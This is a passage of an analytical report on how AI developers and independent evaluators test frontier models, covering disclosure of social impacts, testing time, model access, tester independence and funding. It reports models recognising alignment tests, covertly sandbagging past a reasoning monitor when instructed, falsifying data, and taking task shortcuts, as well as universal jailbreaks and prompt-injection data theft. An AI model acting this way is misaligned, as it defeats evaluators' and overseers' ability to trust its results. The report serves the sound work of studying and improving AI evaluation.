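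Of the social impacts, developers and outsiders both gave the most attention to sensitive content. It accounts for half of the third-party results, and half of the release reports address it. This category is largely what is otherwise called harmful content, for which developers already have rules. Data and moderation labour received the least attention, with only 15 of the 186 release reports (8.06%) mentioning it.

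Reporting on the environment has declined sharply. The average score was about 1.7 for models released in 2022, 0.6 in 2023 and 0.2 in the first nine months of 2025. The trend for bias is less clear. The average bias score fell from about 0.9 in 2022 to 0.6 in 2024 and 0.3 in the second quarter of 2025, but rose to 1.1 in the third quarter, the last in the study. That quarter includes only 11 releases, so the rise could just reflect which companies released models that summer.

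A changing mix of developers might also explain some of the decline, so the researchers compared successive releases from the same company. Meta reported on bias in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. The researchers saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

Some developers publish fairness or environmental results long after launch. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without a report, and its fairness results came a year and a half later. Environmental figures for Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large appeared six to 18 months after those models were released. Late figures are still useful to researchers, but they can't help customers who had to choose a model at launch.

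### Invited testers and independent researchers

The study's third-party figures leave out the outside testers that developers mention most often. The researchers looked at reports that UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research produced in cooperation with developers, but excluded them because the tests concern other domains, such as biosecurity. The average of 2.64 therefore reflects work by academics and other independent researchers, and it isn't evidence that invited testers cover social impacts well.

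Reuel and colleagues don't say how many cooperative reports they looked at or whether any touched on bias or privacy. But their decision fits the tally for GPT-6 Astra, in which no outsider examined a social impact. Developers invite a few organisations to test for severe risks before launch, while university researchers study bias and unequal performance in models already public.

This division of labour has some advantages. A researcher doesn't need a version without safeguards to test whether a model favors some applicants over others, and can publish the results without the developer's approval. Independent researchers also choose their own questions, so a developer can't steer them away from an embarrassing subject.

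However, their work comes too late to affect the release, and it covers some models much better than others. American models received the most third-party evaluations in the study, followed by Chinese ones. The researchers attribute this mainly to popularity. A hospital or school that chooses a less popular model may find that nobody outside the developer has tested it for bias.

### Reputation, methods, politics and regulation

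The interviews offer some explanations for why developers report so little. Only five of the ten interviewees worked for companies, although the abstract calls these developer interviews. Of the others, two worked for non-profits, two at universities and one for a civil society organisation. The researchers found the interviewees through their own contacts and kept them anonymous, so their remarks are informed opinions that may not represent the industry.

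Several interviewees brought up reputation. A university researcher said that companies focus on toxic output to manage corporate risk, whereas bias and unequal performance have less to do with reputation. A company employee gave a similar reason for the silence on the environment, calling it "a touchy subject" on which companies don't want to look bad. Concern for reputation could explain both the attention to toxic output and the silence on the environment, because a developer can retrain a model that produces slurs and report the improvement, but has no quick way to reduce a large electricity bill after publishing it.

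Others blamed a lack of methods. One interviewee said that bias depends heavily on context and that good tests for it don't exist. Another found sensitive content easier to define and measure once the tester has chosen a particular cultural background. A third said that designing a new testing method takes a lot of time. These are real obstacles for bias, privacy and labour, but they are a poor explanation for the decline in environmental reporting, because developers reported such figures in 2022.

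One company employee said that bias gets reasonable attention but is not a priority, and that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay". In July 2025, about two months before the interview, President Donald Trump signed an order barring federal agencies from buying AI systems that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas", and the order singled out diversity, equity and inclusion initiatives (Fortune, 2025). The order applies only to government purchases, and the employee's published remarks don't mention it, so any connection is a guess.

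Developers may find it easier to discuss political bias than bias against particular groups. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) introduced an automated test of whether a model treats opposing political views with equal depth and quality, and gave results for six models. Anthropic had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, well before the order. A model could do well on this test and still favour some groups over others when rating identical job applications.

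The employee who talked about politics said that companies often run these evaluations only if they help to sell the product, if they affect business results or "if regulation forces us". If that is right, better methods alone won't produce much more reporting, because a developer that can measure its carbon emissions well still needs a reason to publish the result.

### What outsiders can find out without the developer

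Outsiders can study some social impacts with an ordinary account, but for others they need facts that only the developer has.

| Subject | What outsiders can find out | What they need from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and unequal performance | How answers change with names, groups or languages | Results for versions that the public can't use |
| Privacy | Whether the model reveals personal details | Which personal data it saw in training |
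| Environment | The electricity an open model uses on their own computers | The chips, running time and data centres used in training |
| Financial costs | What it costs a customer to complete a task | What the developer spent on training |
| Labour | What individual workers tell them | How many people did which tasks, where and for what pay |

Outsiders can test privacy only in part. A researcher can try to make a model reveal someone's phone number, but without the training data it may be impossible to tell whether the model memorised the number it gives, found it through a search tool or made it up. Only 17% of release reports in the study address privacy, so outsiders rarely have much information to start from.

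Open weights make environmental research easier, because researchers can run the model and measure the electricity it uses. The study includes 18 third-party results on environmental costs for Alibaba's models, which were all open in the sample, and none for Anthropic's, which were all closed. There were also none for DeepSeek's models, which were open too, so openness alone doesn't guarantee that outsiders will publish such results. Measuring a model in use also doesn't show how much energy its developer used to train it.

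Even developers may lack some of the facts about their environmental impact, because many rent computing capacity. One interviewee complained that some providers won't disclose the zip code of a data centre. Location matters because the environmental impact of the same amount of computing can vary from place to place. A rule that required developers to publish their emissions might therefore also have to require their suppliers to provide the data.

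Outsiders depend on the developer most for information about labour. The study found no third-party results on this subject, though its search would have missed newspaper investigations, so some may exist. But a journalist who interviews ten data workers can't tell how many others there are or whether the ten are typical.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 has a short passage on these workers, who compare the model's answers, evaluate its safety and try to make it misbehave. Anthropic says it uses only platforms that share its belief in fair and ethical pay, and that its contracts include wellness standards. The passage gives no pay rates, countries or number of workers, so it would probably score 1 on the study's scale. Outsiders would need the contracts and payment records to check Anthropic's claims.

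### Outside tests in the 2026 system cards

The researchers stopped collecting reports in October 2025, so the study does not cover 2026 models. Its scores measure how much developers report, not how good their tests are, so a badly designed bias test could earn 3 if the developer described it in detail, and an excellent test would earn 0 if the developer kept it private.

The researchers also scored the latest version of each document they found, so a developer that improved its report after launch would get full credit even though readers on launch day saw less. This difference can matter, as Google's additions to the Gemini 2.5 Pro card showed. Some of the researchers had also worked on models the study covers. They disclose this and say they treated all models the same way.

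At least one developer, Anthropic, still tests for bias. Its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 included a test of political even-handedness and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. By July, when it released Claude Opus 5, Anthropic had added a section on election integrity.

Each question in the Bias Benchmark describes a short scene involving two people from different groups, and the model must identify which of them did something. Some scenes don't include the answer, so the model should say that it can't tell. Others make the answer clear, and the model should give it whether it matches or contradicts a stereotype. Readers need the results for both kinds of scene, because a model that always answered "can't tell" would show no bias but would fail every question with a clear answer. Academics designed the benchmark, but when Anthropic runs it on Claude, the result is still the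 company's own.

Anthropic says it ran most of the evaluations of Claude Opus 5 in-house. The section headings that mention outside testing concern hacking, prompt injection and alignment, and UK AISI appears under both hacking and alignment. No heading mentions outside testing of bias, privacy or performance across languages, although the headings may not credit everyone who contributed. Neither privacy nor environmental costs has its own heading.

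Anthropic warns that the quality of Claude's output varies by language. It reports three multilingual benchmarks for Claude Opus 5, all in the chapter on capabilities. Such benchmarks can show that a model knows less in one language than in another. They are less likely to reveal a reply that is correct but rude, or a warning about a medicine that a native speaker would misunderstand. A small group of speakers from outside the company could look for these faults before launch without access to secret information.

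OpenAI says in Astra's system card that it filters training data partly to reduce personal information, but doesn't say there how much remains. In OpenAI's own office-software tests, Astra leaked data in 4.5% of runs under the default rules for asking users to confirm actions, and in 4.3% without those rules. The rules did not seem to prevent leaks, though they did reduce unauthorised payments.

The closest thing to an outside privacy test of Astra is Gray Swan's work on prompt injection, which included some attempts to steal data. This work helps show how well Astra protects users' files from an attacker, but not whether the model memorised personal details from its training data, which is what the study's privacy dimension mainly covers.

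OpenAI has used outside testers more broadly before. It says that red-teamers for GPT-4o, a 2024 model that could listen and speak, examined bias and "ungrounded inferences", such as guesses about a speaker that the recording doesn't support. The red-teamers listed fairness, bias and privacy among their fields of expertise, so testing Astra for bias would not have required a new kind of tester.

Google's safety testing has a "societal" category, but the term doesn't necessarily include bias, privacy or labour. The outside test of Gemini 3 Pro closest to this category covered extremism and harms to democracy. Good results on such a test wouldn't rule out bias, since a model could refuse every extremist request and still give worse advice to people who write in Swahili.

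Developers' own benchmark results would also benefit from outside checks. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 results on 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half of the cases. These figures cover all kinds of benchmarks, so the rates for bias tests may be different. An outsider with ordinary access to a released Claude model could rerun the Bias Benchmark to check Anthropic's figures.

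## How much time, access and independence the testers have

Outsiders who rerun a public benchmark on a released model can take as long as they need. Those who test a model before launch have less freedom, because the developer decides when they get the model, which version they get, and how much of it they can see. Sometimes the developer also pays them or reviews their report before publication.

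These conditions matter most when a tester reports finding little. Failing to break a safeguard in one afternoon shows much less than breaking it would, because someone with more time or more access to the system might succeed, while a successful break shows that the safeguard can be broken, however short the test. Hurried tests can also exaggerate a danger, for instance when nobody has time to check a surprising result, but missing a danger is the greater worry.

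### How long testers get

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with EU law, calls at least 20 business days of testing appropriate for most severe risks and testing methods. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group for outside testers, issued in 2025, describes the same period as often necessary for substantially new systems.

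Testers usually get much less. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the testing periods that developers and evaluators had disclosed. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, drafted the list, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it. miclchen still advises anyone who needs verified figures to consult the originals. Most entries quote the system card or the evaluator's report, so they are easy to check. The table gives a selection and adds two periods for GPT-6 Astra: Apollo Research's, from OpenAI's system card, and SecureBio's, from a disclosure that NPR reported.

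| Release | Tester | Reported period | Share of 20 business days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 15% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | 15% at most |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | SecureBio | 4 business days | 20% |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | About 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | About 30% |
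| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | About 30% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | About 50% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | About 75% |

SecureBio had four days to test Astra, although OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days. SecureBio had already reduced the scope of its work to fit into five days.

UK AISI also ran short of time on Astra. It did not finish testing the model on long tasks with software tools, so it was less sure how Astra could use its abilities to evade monitoring in practice.

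The published testing periods are less precise than they look. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, two models from April 2025, lists METR's testing period as 15 days, while METR lists it as three weeks. The two figures agree if OpenAI counted only working days, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it did. Outsiders had GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch in 2024, but that period covers the whole red-teaming programme, and OpenAI doesn't say how long any individual tester had the model. miclchen warns that the list may not represent the industry, because no testing period is public for many of the models that outsiders tested before launch. Google's only entry is for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which outsiders tested for "a number of weeks" in 2024.

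Counting days also ignores team size. Microsoft assigned more than 70 experts to red-team GPT-5 over several weeks, far more labour than a small non-profit could supply in the same time. But miclchen points out that Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, so the largest team on the list was also one of the least independent.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses. In that time, testers can run existing tests and try familiar ways of getting round safeguards, but they usually can't design a new test, adapt an old one to an unfamiliar model, or repeat a test that failed for technical reasons.

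Apollo ran one task on Astra 10,000 times, which was enough to measure a low rate of falsified data. But more runs would not have stopped Astra from recognising that it was in a test. Apollo would have needed to build a more convincing task, which takes people much longer than it takes a computer to repeat an old one.

Apollo faced a similar constraint with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave it one checkpoint on January 24, 2026 and another on January 26, before the February 5 launch. In the system card passage that miclchen quotes, Anthropic explains that Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop. Apollo therefore decided not to give a formal assessment. The first checkpoint came 12 days before the launch, but Apollo has indicated that it had less time than that to test.

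Apollo decided not to publish results for Opus 4.6, so its involvement is not evidence for or against the model's safety. A reader who saw only Apollo's name in the card might still count the model as tested for deception. For Astra, Apollo published results but called them weak evidence. Both choices are honest, but a developer can more easily use published results to write a favourable sentence in a launch post.

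Testers can't plan their work when they don't know the release schedule. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the abilities of AI systems, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, blamed this on the companies' bargaining power. An evaluator that insists on more time may get no access.

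Developers have reasons to keep tests short. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a longer test takes up staff time and can delay a release, and that a model may change so much during 20 business days that the outsiders' version no longer resembles the final one. A developer could reduce this second problem by supplying an early checkpoint for designing the tests and a late one for running them. OpenAI's arrangement with METR for GPT-5 allowed some time for this. METR received its first checkpoint on July 10, 2025, and shared preliminary results on August 1. OpenAI released the model on August 7.

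Short notice also favours testers such as SecureBio and Irregular, which already have tasks to run. A group that wanted to test a new model's legal advice or its treatment of different languages would first have to write questions and agree on how to grade the answers, and two weeks' notice leaves little time to do that.

### What testers can see

Most outside testers use a model much as a customer does, by sending requests and reading the answers. Charnock and colleagues call this black-box access. It can still go well beyond public access, because the developer may show testers the model's written reasoning, switch off its filters, or supply a version that never refuses.

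Testers can learn more about a model through two deeper kinds of access. Grey-box access lets them see some of the model's internal signals and retrain it on data of their choice. White-box access lets them inspect and alter all of its internal workings. Charnock and colleagues define three access levels by combining these kinds of access with the information a developer shares and the time it allows.

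| Level | What testers can do | What the developer tells them | What the test can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests, read answers and reasoning, switch off filters | The outlines of the training data and internal tests, with more detail on safeguards | Basic assurance; likely to catch only obvious weaknesses |
| AL2 | Also retrain the model and see the probabilities behind its answers | Also the settings in use and how the developer ran its own tests | Better estimates of ability and harder tests of safeguards |
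| AL3 | Also inspect and change the model's internal workings | Also full internal reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | The most accurate assessment, including of abilities that ordinary requests fail to reveal |

The probabilities at AL2 are useful because a language model selects each piece of text from many possibilities, some very unlikely. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts on average, a tester who can only send requests has about a 61% chance of never seeing it in 500 attempts. A tester who can read the probabilities may be able to estimate the rate from far fewer attempts.

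Retraining a model can help testers tell whether it refuses to help with a weapon because it lacks the knowledge or because its developer trained it to refuse. If a small amount of retraining produces good answers, the model probably had the knowledge already, and someone who stole the model could get at that knowledge too.

Each level includes a testing period of at least 20 business days, and AL3 requires more. SecureBio and Apollo each had fewer than 20 business days to test Astra, so neither had everything in the lowest level. Other outside testers had more than that level's access in one respect, because the four organisations that looked for jailbreaks could see which layer of Astra's safeguards had blocked a request. Charnock and colleagues class this as grey-box access. They don't expect a developer to offer the same level on every dimension, so it makes sense to look at time, access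 and information separately.

Developers can share information about their internal tests in as little as one sentence. When METR tested GPT-5, OpenAI gave it a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. Such a statement could alert METR to a serious disagreement but would not let it check whether OpenAI had run its tests well. But for some tests of safeguards, OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their filters and details of their design and known weaknesses.

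OpenAI's results for Astra strengthen the case for letting outsiders examine a model's internals. A model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, which researchers call sandbagging, and many testers rely on its written reasoning to catch this. When OpenAI told Astra to lower its score on such a test, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

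OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. Astra had been instructed to sandbag, so the test doesn't show that it would do so unprompted. Still, outside testers who see a low score and innocent-looking reasoning now have less reason to trust them. White-box methods, which examine signals inside the model, might help, but the evidence for this comes mostly from open models. When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried these methods on a closed model.

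Outside testers cannot always see a model's reasoning. UK AISI planned to monitor Astra during hacking tests using summaries of its reasoning, but the public interface did not always supply them. In some long simulated attacks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing.

The main objection to deeper access is security. Charnock and colleagues note that probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and that a dishonest evaluator could use an unrestricted version to plan a cyberattack. An evaluator that works for several developers might also accidentally carry one company's methods to another. They think companies can manage these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, giving testers temporary accounts and recording the testers' activity. They consider AL2 already feasible for frontier developers. They acknowledge that they relied on public information about current practice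 and that others may read the EU code differently.

Security concerns are a weaker reason to deny testers more time or an account of how the developer ran its own tests. They are weaker still as a reason to limit testing for ordinary errors, which outsiders can count using a near-final version of the model and the tools customers will have.

A related problem is that testers may not want to show the developer their questions, and Google has tried to solve it. Isaac and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that, under the old trade-off, either outside testers sent Google their questions, which a later model might learn from, or Google gave them its model, which they might leak. Google had promised not to keep the questions, but the testers had to trust that promise.

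In the double-blind pilot, the model and the questions went into a sealed environment on Google's cloud service. Cryptographic checks let Google verify that the outside testers could not read the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and let the testers verify that Google could not read their questions.

In their post, Isaac and colleagues don't give any scores, name the confidential benchmarks, identify the exact version of Flash Lite, or explain which partner did what. They refer readers to a technical report for the methods and findings. The exercise is meant to keep the questions secret, but a developer could still publish each benchmark's subject and the model's score.

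The pilot protects black-box testing but doesn't give testers deeper access, since the weights remain hidden. Charnock and colleagues think similar privacy tools could eventually support white-box tests of closed models, but only if the tools become more efficient.

Evaluators can also protect their questions in simpler ways. SecureBio keeps part of each test entirely private and compares a model's score on that part with its score on the rest. A much higher score on the questions others have seen would suggest that the model had learned them in advance. SecureBio also gives developers only overall scores, so they can't train a model to do better on particular questions.

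### Which version they test

Even a long test with deep access is weak evidence about a product if the developer changes the product afterwards. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, is an example. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert red-teaming. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests, and this one got past the safeguards against misuse for hacking.

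OpenAI says it dealt with the problem before launch, and that its own external red-teaming campaigns confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for hacking. But UK AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the article, concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

That conclusion is a little too strong, because OpenAI also cited outside red-teamers, and Hashim himself notes that the company monitors users and bans suspicious accounts. Still, the best-known tester had found a serious vulnerability and could not check the fix. Blocking known jailbreaks is also easier than blocking new ones. UK AISI's finding about the earlier safeguards was solid, but no one could use it to judge whether the released safeguards were better or worse.

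A release report can describe this sequence accurately and still mislead. OpenAI could truthfully write of GPT-5.5 that "UK AISI tested our safeguards" and, if it is right about the fixes, that "we fixed the problems they found". A reader might then assume that UK AISI had approved the final version.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers several checkpoints of the model and presents its main results for one that "was stated to be the representative launch candidate". SecureBio had no independent way of confirming this in its summary, so readers have to rely on OpenAI's word that the tested model represents the released one.

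SecureBio measured Sol's knowledge of biology before release, with OpenAI's content filters off. It tested the safeguards only after OpenAI had released the model to a limited group of organisations on June 26, 2026. Sol refused 66% of high-risk requests, whereas the best models refuse more than 90%. These results covered the released model, but they came too late to affect the decision to begin the limited release, though they could still inform a decision about a wider release.

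The version without refusals can also perform tasks that the launch version won't attempt. On one test about evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, Sol's unrestricted version set a record. The safeguarded launch candidate refused outright, so either result alone would give a poor picture of the model.

Testers must also decide how to score a refusal. In OpenAI's run of SecureBio's virology test, Astra answered 55.8% of the questions correctly. Counting every refusal as a success raises the score to 63.1%, which OpenAI intends as an upper bound because the model might have known every answer it withheld. SecureBio left refusals out of the calculation and reported 57.8%. None of these figures is wrong, but anyone comparing two models needs scores that treat refusals the same way.

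### How the setup changes the result

The same model can score very differently depending on the software around it, which OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls the harness. The harness gives the model tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry failed steps. A model that loses its place halfway through a long attack may finish it if the harness preserves the important details.

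OpenAI published guidance in May 2026 to influence emerging standards for outside tests. OpenAI asks evaluators to state which of three claims their test supports, since each requires a different setup. To show the most a model can do, testers should give it the best tools and a generous budget. To compare models fairly, they should test every model under the same conditions, even if those conditions hold one of them back. To find out whether a safeguard can withstand an attack, they should give the attacker the resources a real one would have.

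The number of tokens (units of text) a model can process during a test can matter as much as the time testers have. When UK AISI tested models on simulated networks, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest limit. A low score under a small limit may therefore reflect the limit more than the model's ability. OpenAI recommends calling such a result a lower bound, which is sensible for any outside test that stops for lack of time.

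The guidance also lists ways a test can mislead even when it is set up well. The questions may be faulty. The model may have seen the answers in training, refuse to take part, do badly on purpose, or find a shortcut that earns credit without doing the task. Shortcuts made a large difference in METR's test of GPT-5.4, which estimated how long a task the model could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. The first estimate was about 13 hours. It fell to about six hours after people reviewed the runs and removed successes that depended on shortcuts.

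Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to hide its abilities when it suggested that a high score might block the model's release. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but the result is less reassuring because in 52% of the samples with this incentive, its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment. No samples showed such signs in a version without the incentive. OpenAI gives METR and Apollo access to the model's reasoning for tests like this. Without that access, Apollo could have reported only that the model answered correctly.

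OpenAI advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models and asks them to run at least one baseline in Codex, its own coding tool. This makes outsiders less likely to underestimate a model because they are unfamiliar with it. If they did nothing else, they could also end up with the same blind spots as OpenAI's staff. But OpenAI presents the Codex baseline as a minimum, and SecureBio says it kept control of its methods for GPT-5.6 Sol after hearing OpenAI's suggestions.

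OpenAI says in a footnote that its guidance does not try to settle how outsiders should test for misalignment, although Apollo and UK AISI both later did such work on Astra. The guidance recommends that reports disclose the claim, the tasks, the system, the budget, the methods and the checks for errors, but it does not mention how long the developer gave the testers or who paid them. A report could therefore follow every recommendation without revealing that the testers had only four days.

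### Who pays and who controls the report

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study presented at an ICML workshop in 2026, traced the tests in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them and to their funders. Of the 519 tests it mapped, 68% were internal and about 166 came from outsiders, a little over two per card. The study counts tests regardless of size, so a week of work by METR could count the same as a short benchmark.

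The same outside organisations appeared in several developers' cards, and developers had funded some of the evaluators whose work they cited. The rest of the funding came mainly from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was more concentrated than chance would explain. If one large funder lost interest in a risk, several developers could lose their outside tester for it. Funders' interests may also partly explain why so much outside testing concerns severe risks, though shared funding doesn't prove this. The study could map only the links that evaluators and funders disclose, so there may be others.

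*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and co-authors, describes a field made up of a few specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government bodies. They mostly test the model itself and seldom examine the developer's security or management. If an evaluator and a large developer fall out, the evaluator may lose much of its work, while the developer has few other evaluators to turn to.

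Evaluators have different policies on payment from AI companies. SecureBio asks companies to cover its costs for some work and accepts no payment for other work. It discloses which arrangement applied and never takes payment that depends on the results. METR said in one report that it accepts no payment from AI companies or their employees, except that it gets access to their products without paying for all the computing power it uses. It acknowledged that this access, and its work with unreleased models, encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

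Testers can also have personal ties to AI developers. NPR reports that METR works in a research centre that also hosts some developers' staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees. METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, said that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. A rule against all such ties might therefore exclude many of the best testers. If testers disclose their ties, readers can at least decide how much those ties matter.

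AEF-1 is a standard meant to set minimum conditions for outside testing. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), these cover access to the model, payments that depend on the outcome, and when people with a conflict of interest should step aside. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, says it asks for a version of the model without safeguards, discloses which versions it used and how much time it had, and tells readers if either was insufficient. It also says it chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public report.

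SecureBio shows the report to the developer before publication so that the developer can identify confidential business information for removal. The developer may not use this right to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. If SecureBio removes anything, it tells readers whether the missing material affects its conclusions, which is especially useful because they can't judge that themselves.

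Excerpts from OpenAI's contracts require assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing. This appears to give OpenAI more control than SecureBio's principles allow. The approval rule is compatible with those principles if OpenAI withholds approval only to protect secrets. They would conflict if OpenAI classed an embarrassing finding as confidential, for example because it came from an unreleased model. SecureBio has published its own reports on OpenAI's models, including one on GPT-5.5, so the rule has not prevented it from publishing independently.

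AEF-1 also can't make a developer provide what it recommends. SecureBio had four business days to test Astra, although AEF-1 says evaluators often need 20. SecureBio followed the standard by disclosing the shortfall, and the test went ahead. An evaluator could refuse to work on such terms, but then the model might launch with no outside test of its biological risks.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes separating the people who pay for testing from the people who choose the tester. A separately governed administrator would collect the money and pay evaluators when they complete agreed stages of the work. It would not need to see the findings, since knowing them might threaten its impartiality. It would pay evaluators on the same terms whether their findings were favorable or not.

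Such a fund would weaken the financial tie, but money is only part of the developer's influence. UK AISI is a state body that doesn't depend on developers for its income, yet it had only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 and could not verify the final safeguards of GPT-5.5.

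## What is published about the tests and the response to them

People outside a company can learn from a test only if the developer or the tester publishes enough about it, and the test makes a model safer only if the developer acts on the results. Several groups have measured how much developers disclose, and a November 2026 study looked for evidence that developers respond to what outside testers find. The groups examined different models and scored them differently, so they sometimes disagree about the same developer.

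### Nine developers in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the widest scope of these reviews. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. The summer 2026 edition covers nine developers and 37 indicators, and uses evidence up to June 3. The institute's staff collected public documents and sent each developer a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven independent experts then graded the developers in six domains. The experts decided for themselves how much each indicator should count, and not every expert graded every domain.

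The institute examined one flagship model from each developer. Outside testing before release is one of six indicators in the risk assessment domain and has no grade of its own. For the domain as a whole, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-, while DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral failed. These grades also reflect the developers' own tests and the rewards they offer for reporting flaws, so the evidence behind the grades is more useful here.

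| Developer and model | Outside testers | Risks examined | Who can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI | Hacking; misalignment | The tester, after Anthropic's review; Anthropic also writes a summary |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, CAISI, UK AISI, other red-teamers | Deception; biology; hacking | Depends on the tester and the test |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Weapons; hacking; loss of control; manipulation | Google writes a summary |
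| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI, Handshake AI, Deloitte, Faculty, Frontier Design | Deception; hacking; biology; harmful requests; jailbreaks | Not stated |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None, according to Z.ai | None | Does not apply |
| DeepSeek V4; Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max; Mistral Large 3 | No public mention | No public mention | No public mention |

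Meta's list of eight outside organisations is the longest, but it may overstate the amount of testing. Four of the eight worked on biosecurity, and their work included modelling threats and interpreting results, so some of them may have mainly given advice rather than run tests. Meta also bought a large stake in Scale AI in 2025, so it is doubtful whether that company counts as an outsider.

None of the work in the table concerns factual errors, bias or privacy. The institute asked about safety testing, so developers may have left out other outside work. But one expert on the grading panel complained that developers use an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and don't discuss how they choose which risks to examine.

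A separate indicator covers whether outside experts checked the developer's own safety tests. The institute looked for any mention of such checks for the nine flagship models and found none. The testers in the table ran their own tests, which are valuable but don't show whether the developer made a mistake in its internal work. Checking that work is possible, since OpenAI had its gpt-oss procedure reviewed by outsiders. Such checks could apply to many tests, because most of those that *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped were internal.

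The survey answers also show who controls what is published. OpenAI's approval rule applies to details of work done before a release, while outsiders who test a released model on their own can publish without asking. OpenAI has the final say over its system cards and Google over its model cards, though OpenAI first shows testers its summaries so that they can check the facts. OpenAI adds that some testers, including UK AISI and CAISI in some of their work, prefer to keep their full findings private. A government institute that publishes nothing may therefore have chosen not to.

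OpenAI also told the institute that outside testers finished only after many OpenAI employees had begun using the model. Meta's outside testers finished before broad internal use. A late finding can still change the public release, but it can't prevent harm inside the company, where employees may be using the model to write code or run research.

### What changed between the two editions

Meta and Google disclosed more about outside testing in the summer 2026 edition than in the winter 2025 edition. The Future of Life Institute had found no mention by Meta of outside testing for Llama 4, but Meta named eight organisations for Muse Spark. Google had described its testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro only as civil society and commercial organisations, but it named three for Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, the longest period Google gave any tester fell from 3–5 weeks to 2–3 weeks.

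xAI and Z.ai moved the other way. xAI had told the institute in 2025 that it commissioned outside tests of Grok 4, and that at least one tester had access for more than five weeks. It did not answer the 2026 survey, and the institute found no details in the card for Grok 4.1. This could mean that xAI stopped using outside testers or only that it stopped answering questions. Z.ai had reported working with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a body under a Chinese ministry, on "general safety issues". It then reported no outside testing before release for GLM-5.

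The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it, so it has to assume that official reports are true. It also acknowledges that it often can't distinguish a developer that does little from one that discloses little, and both get low grades. The grades are therefore a poor measure of how much testing takes place, though a customer may not mind, since neither developer has provided evidence of safety.

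The Future of Life Institute's general verdict hardly changed between the summer and winter editions of its *AI Safety Index*. In the summer edition, its experts noted that neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind had an independent audit of its safety tests. In the winter edition (2025), the institute concluded that even the strongest developers lacked independent oversight.

### Chinese models and AI agents

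The index examines one model per developer, which leaves out most releases. The research firm SemiAnalysis tried to count every release from nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the main figures, citing a Reuters report. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. For 31 of them, or 3.6%, it found a published safety result that it could match to the specific model. Only nine of the 857, or 1.1%, had such a result available by launch.

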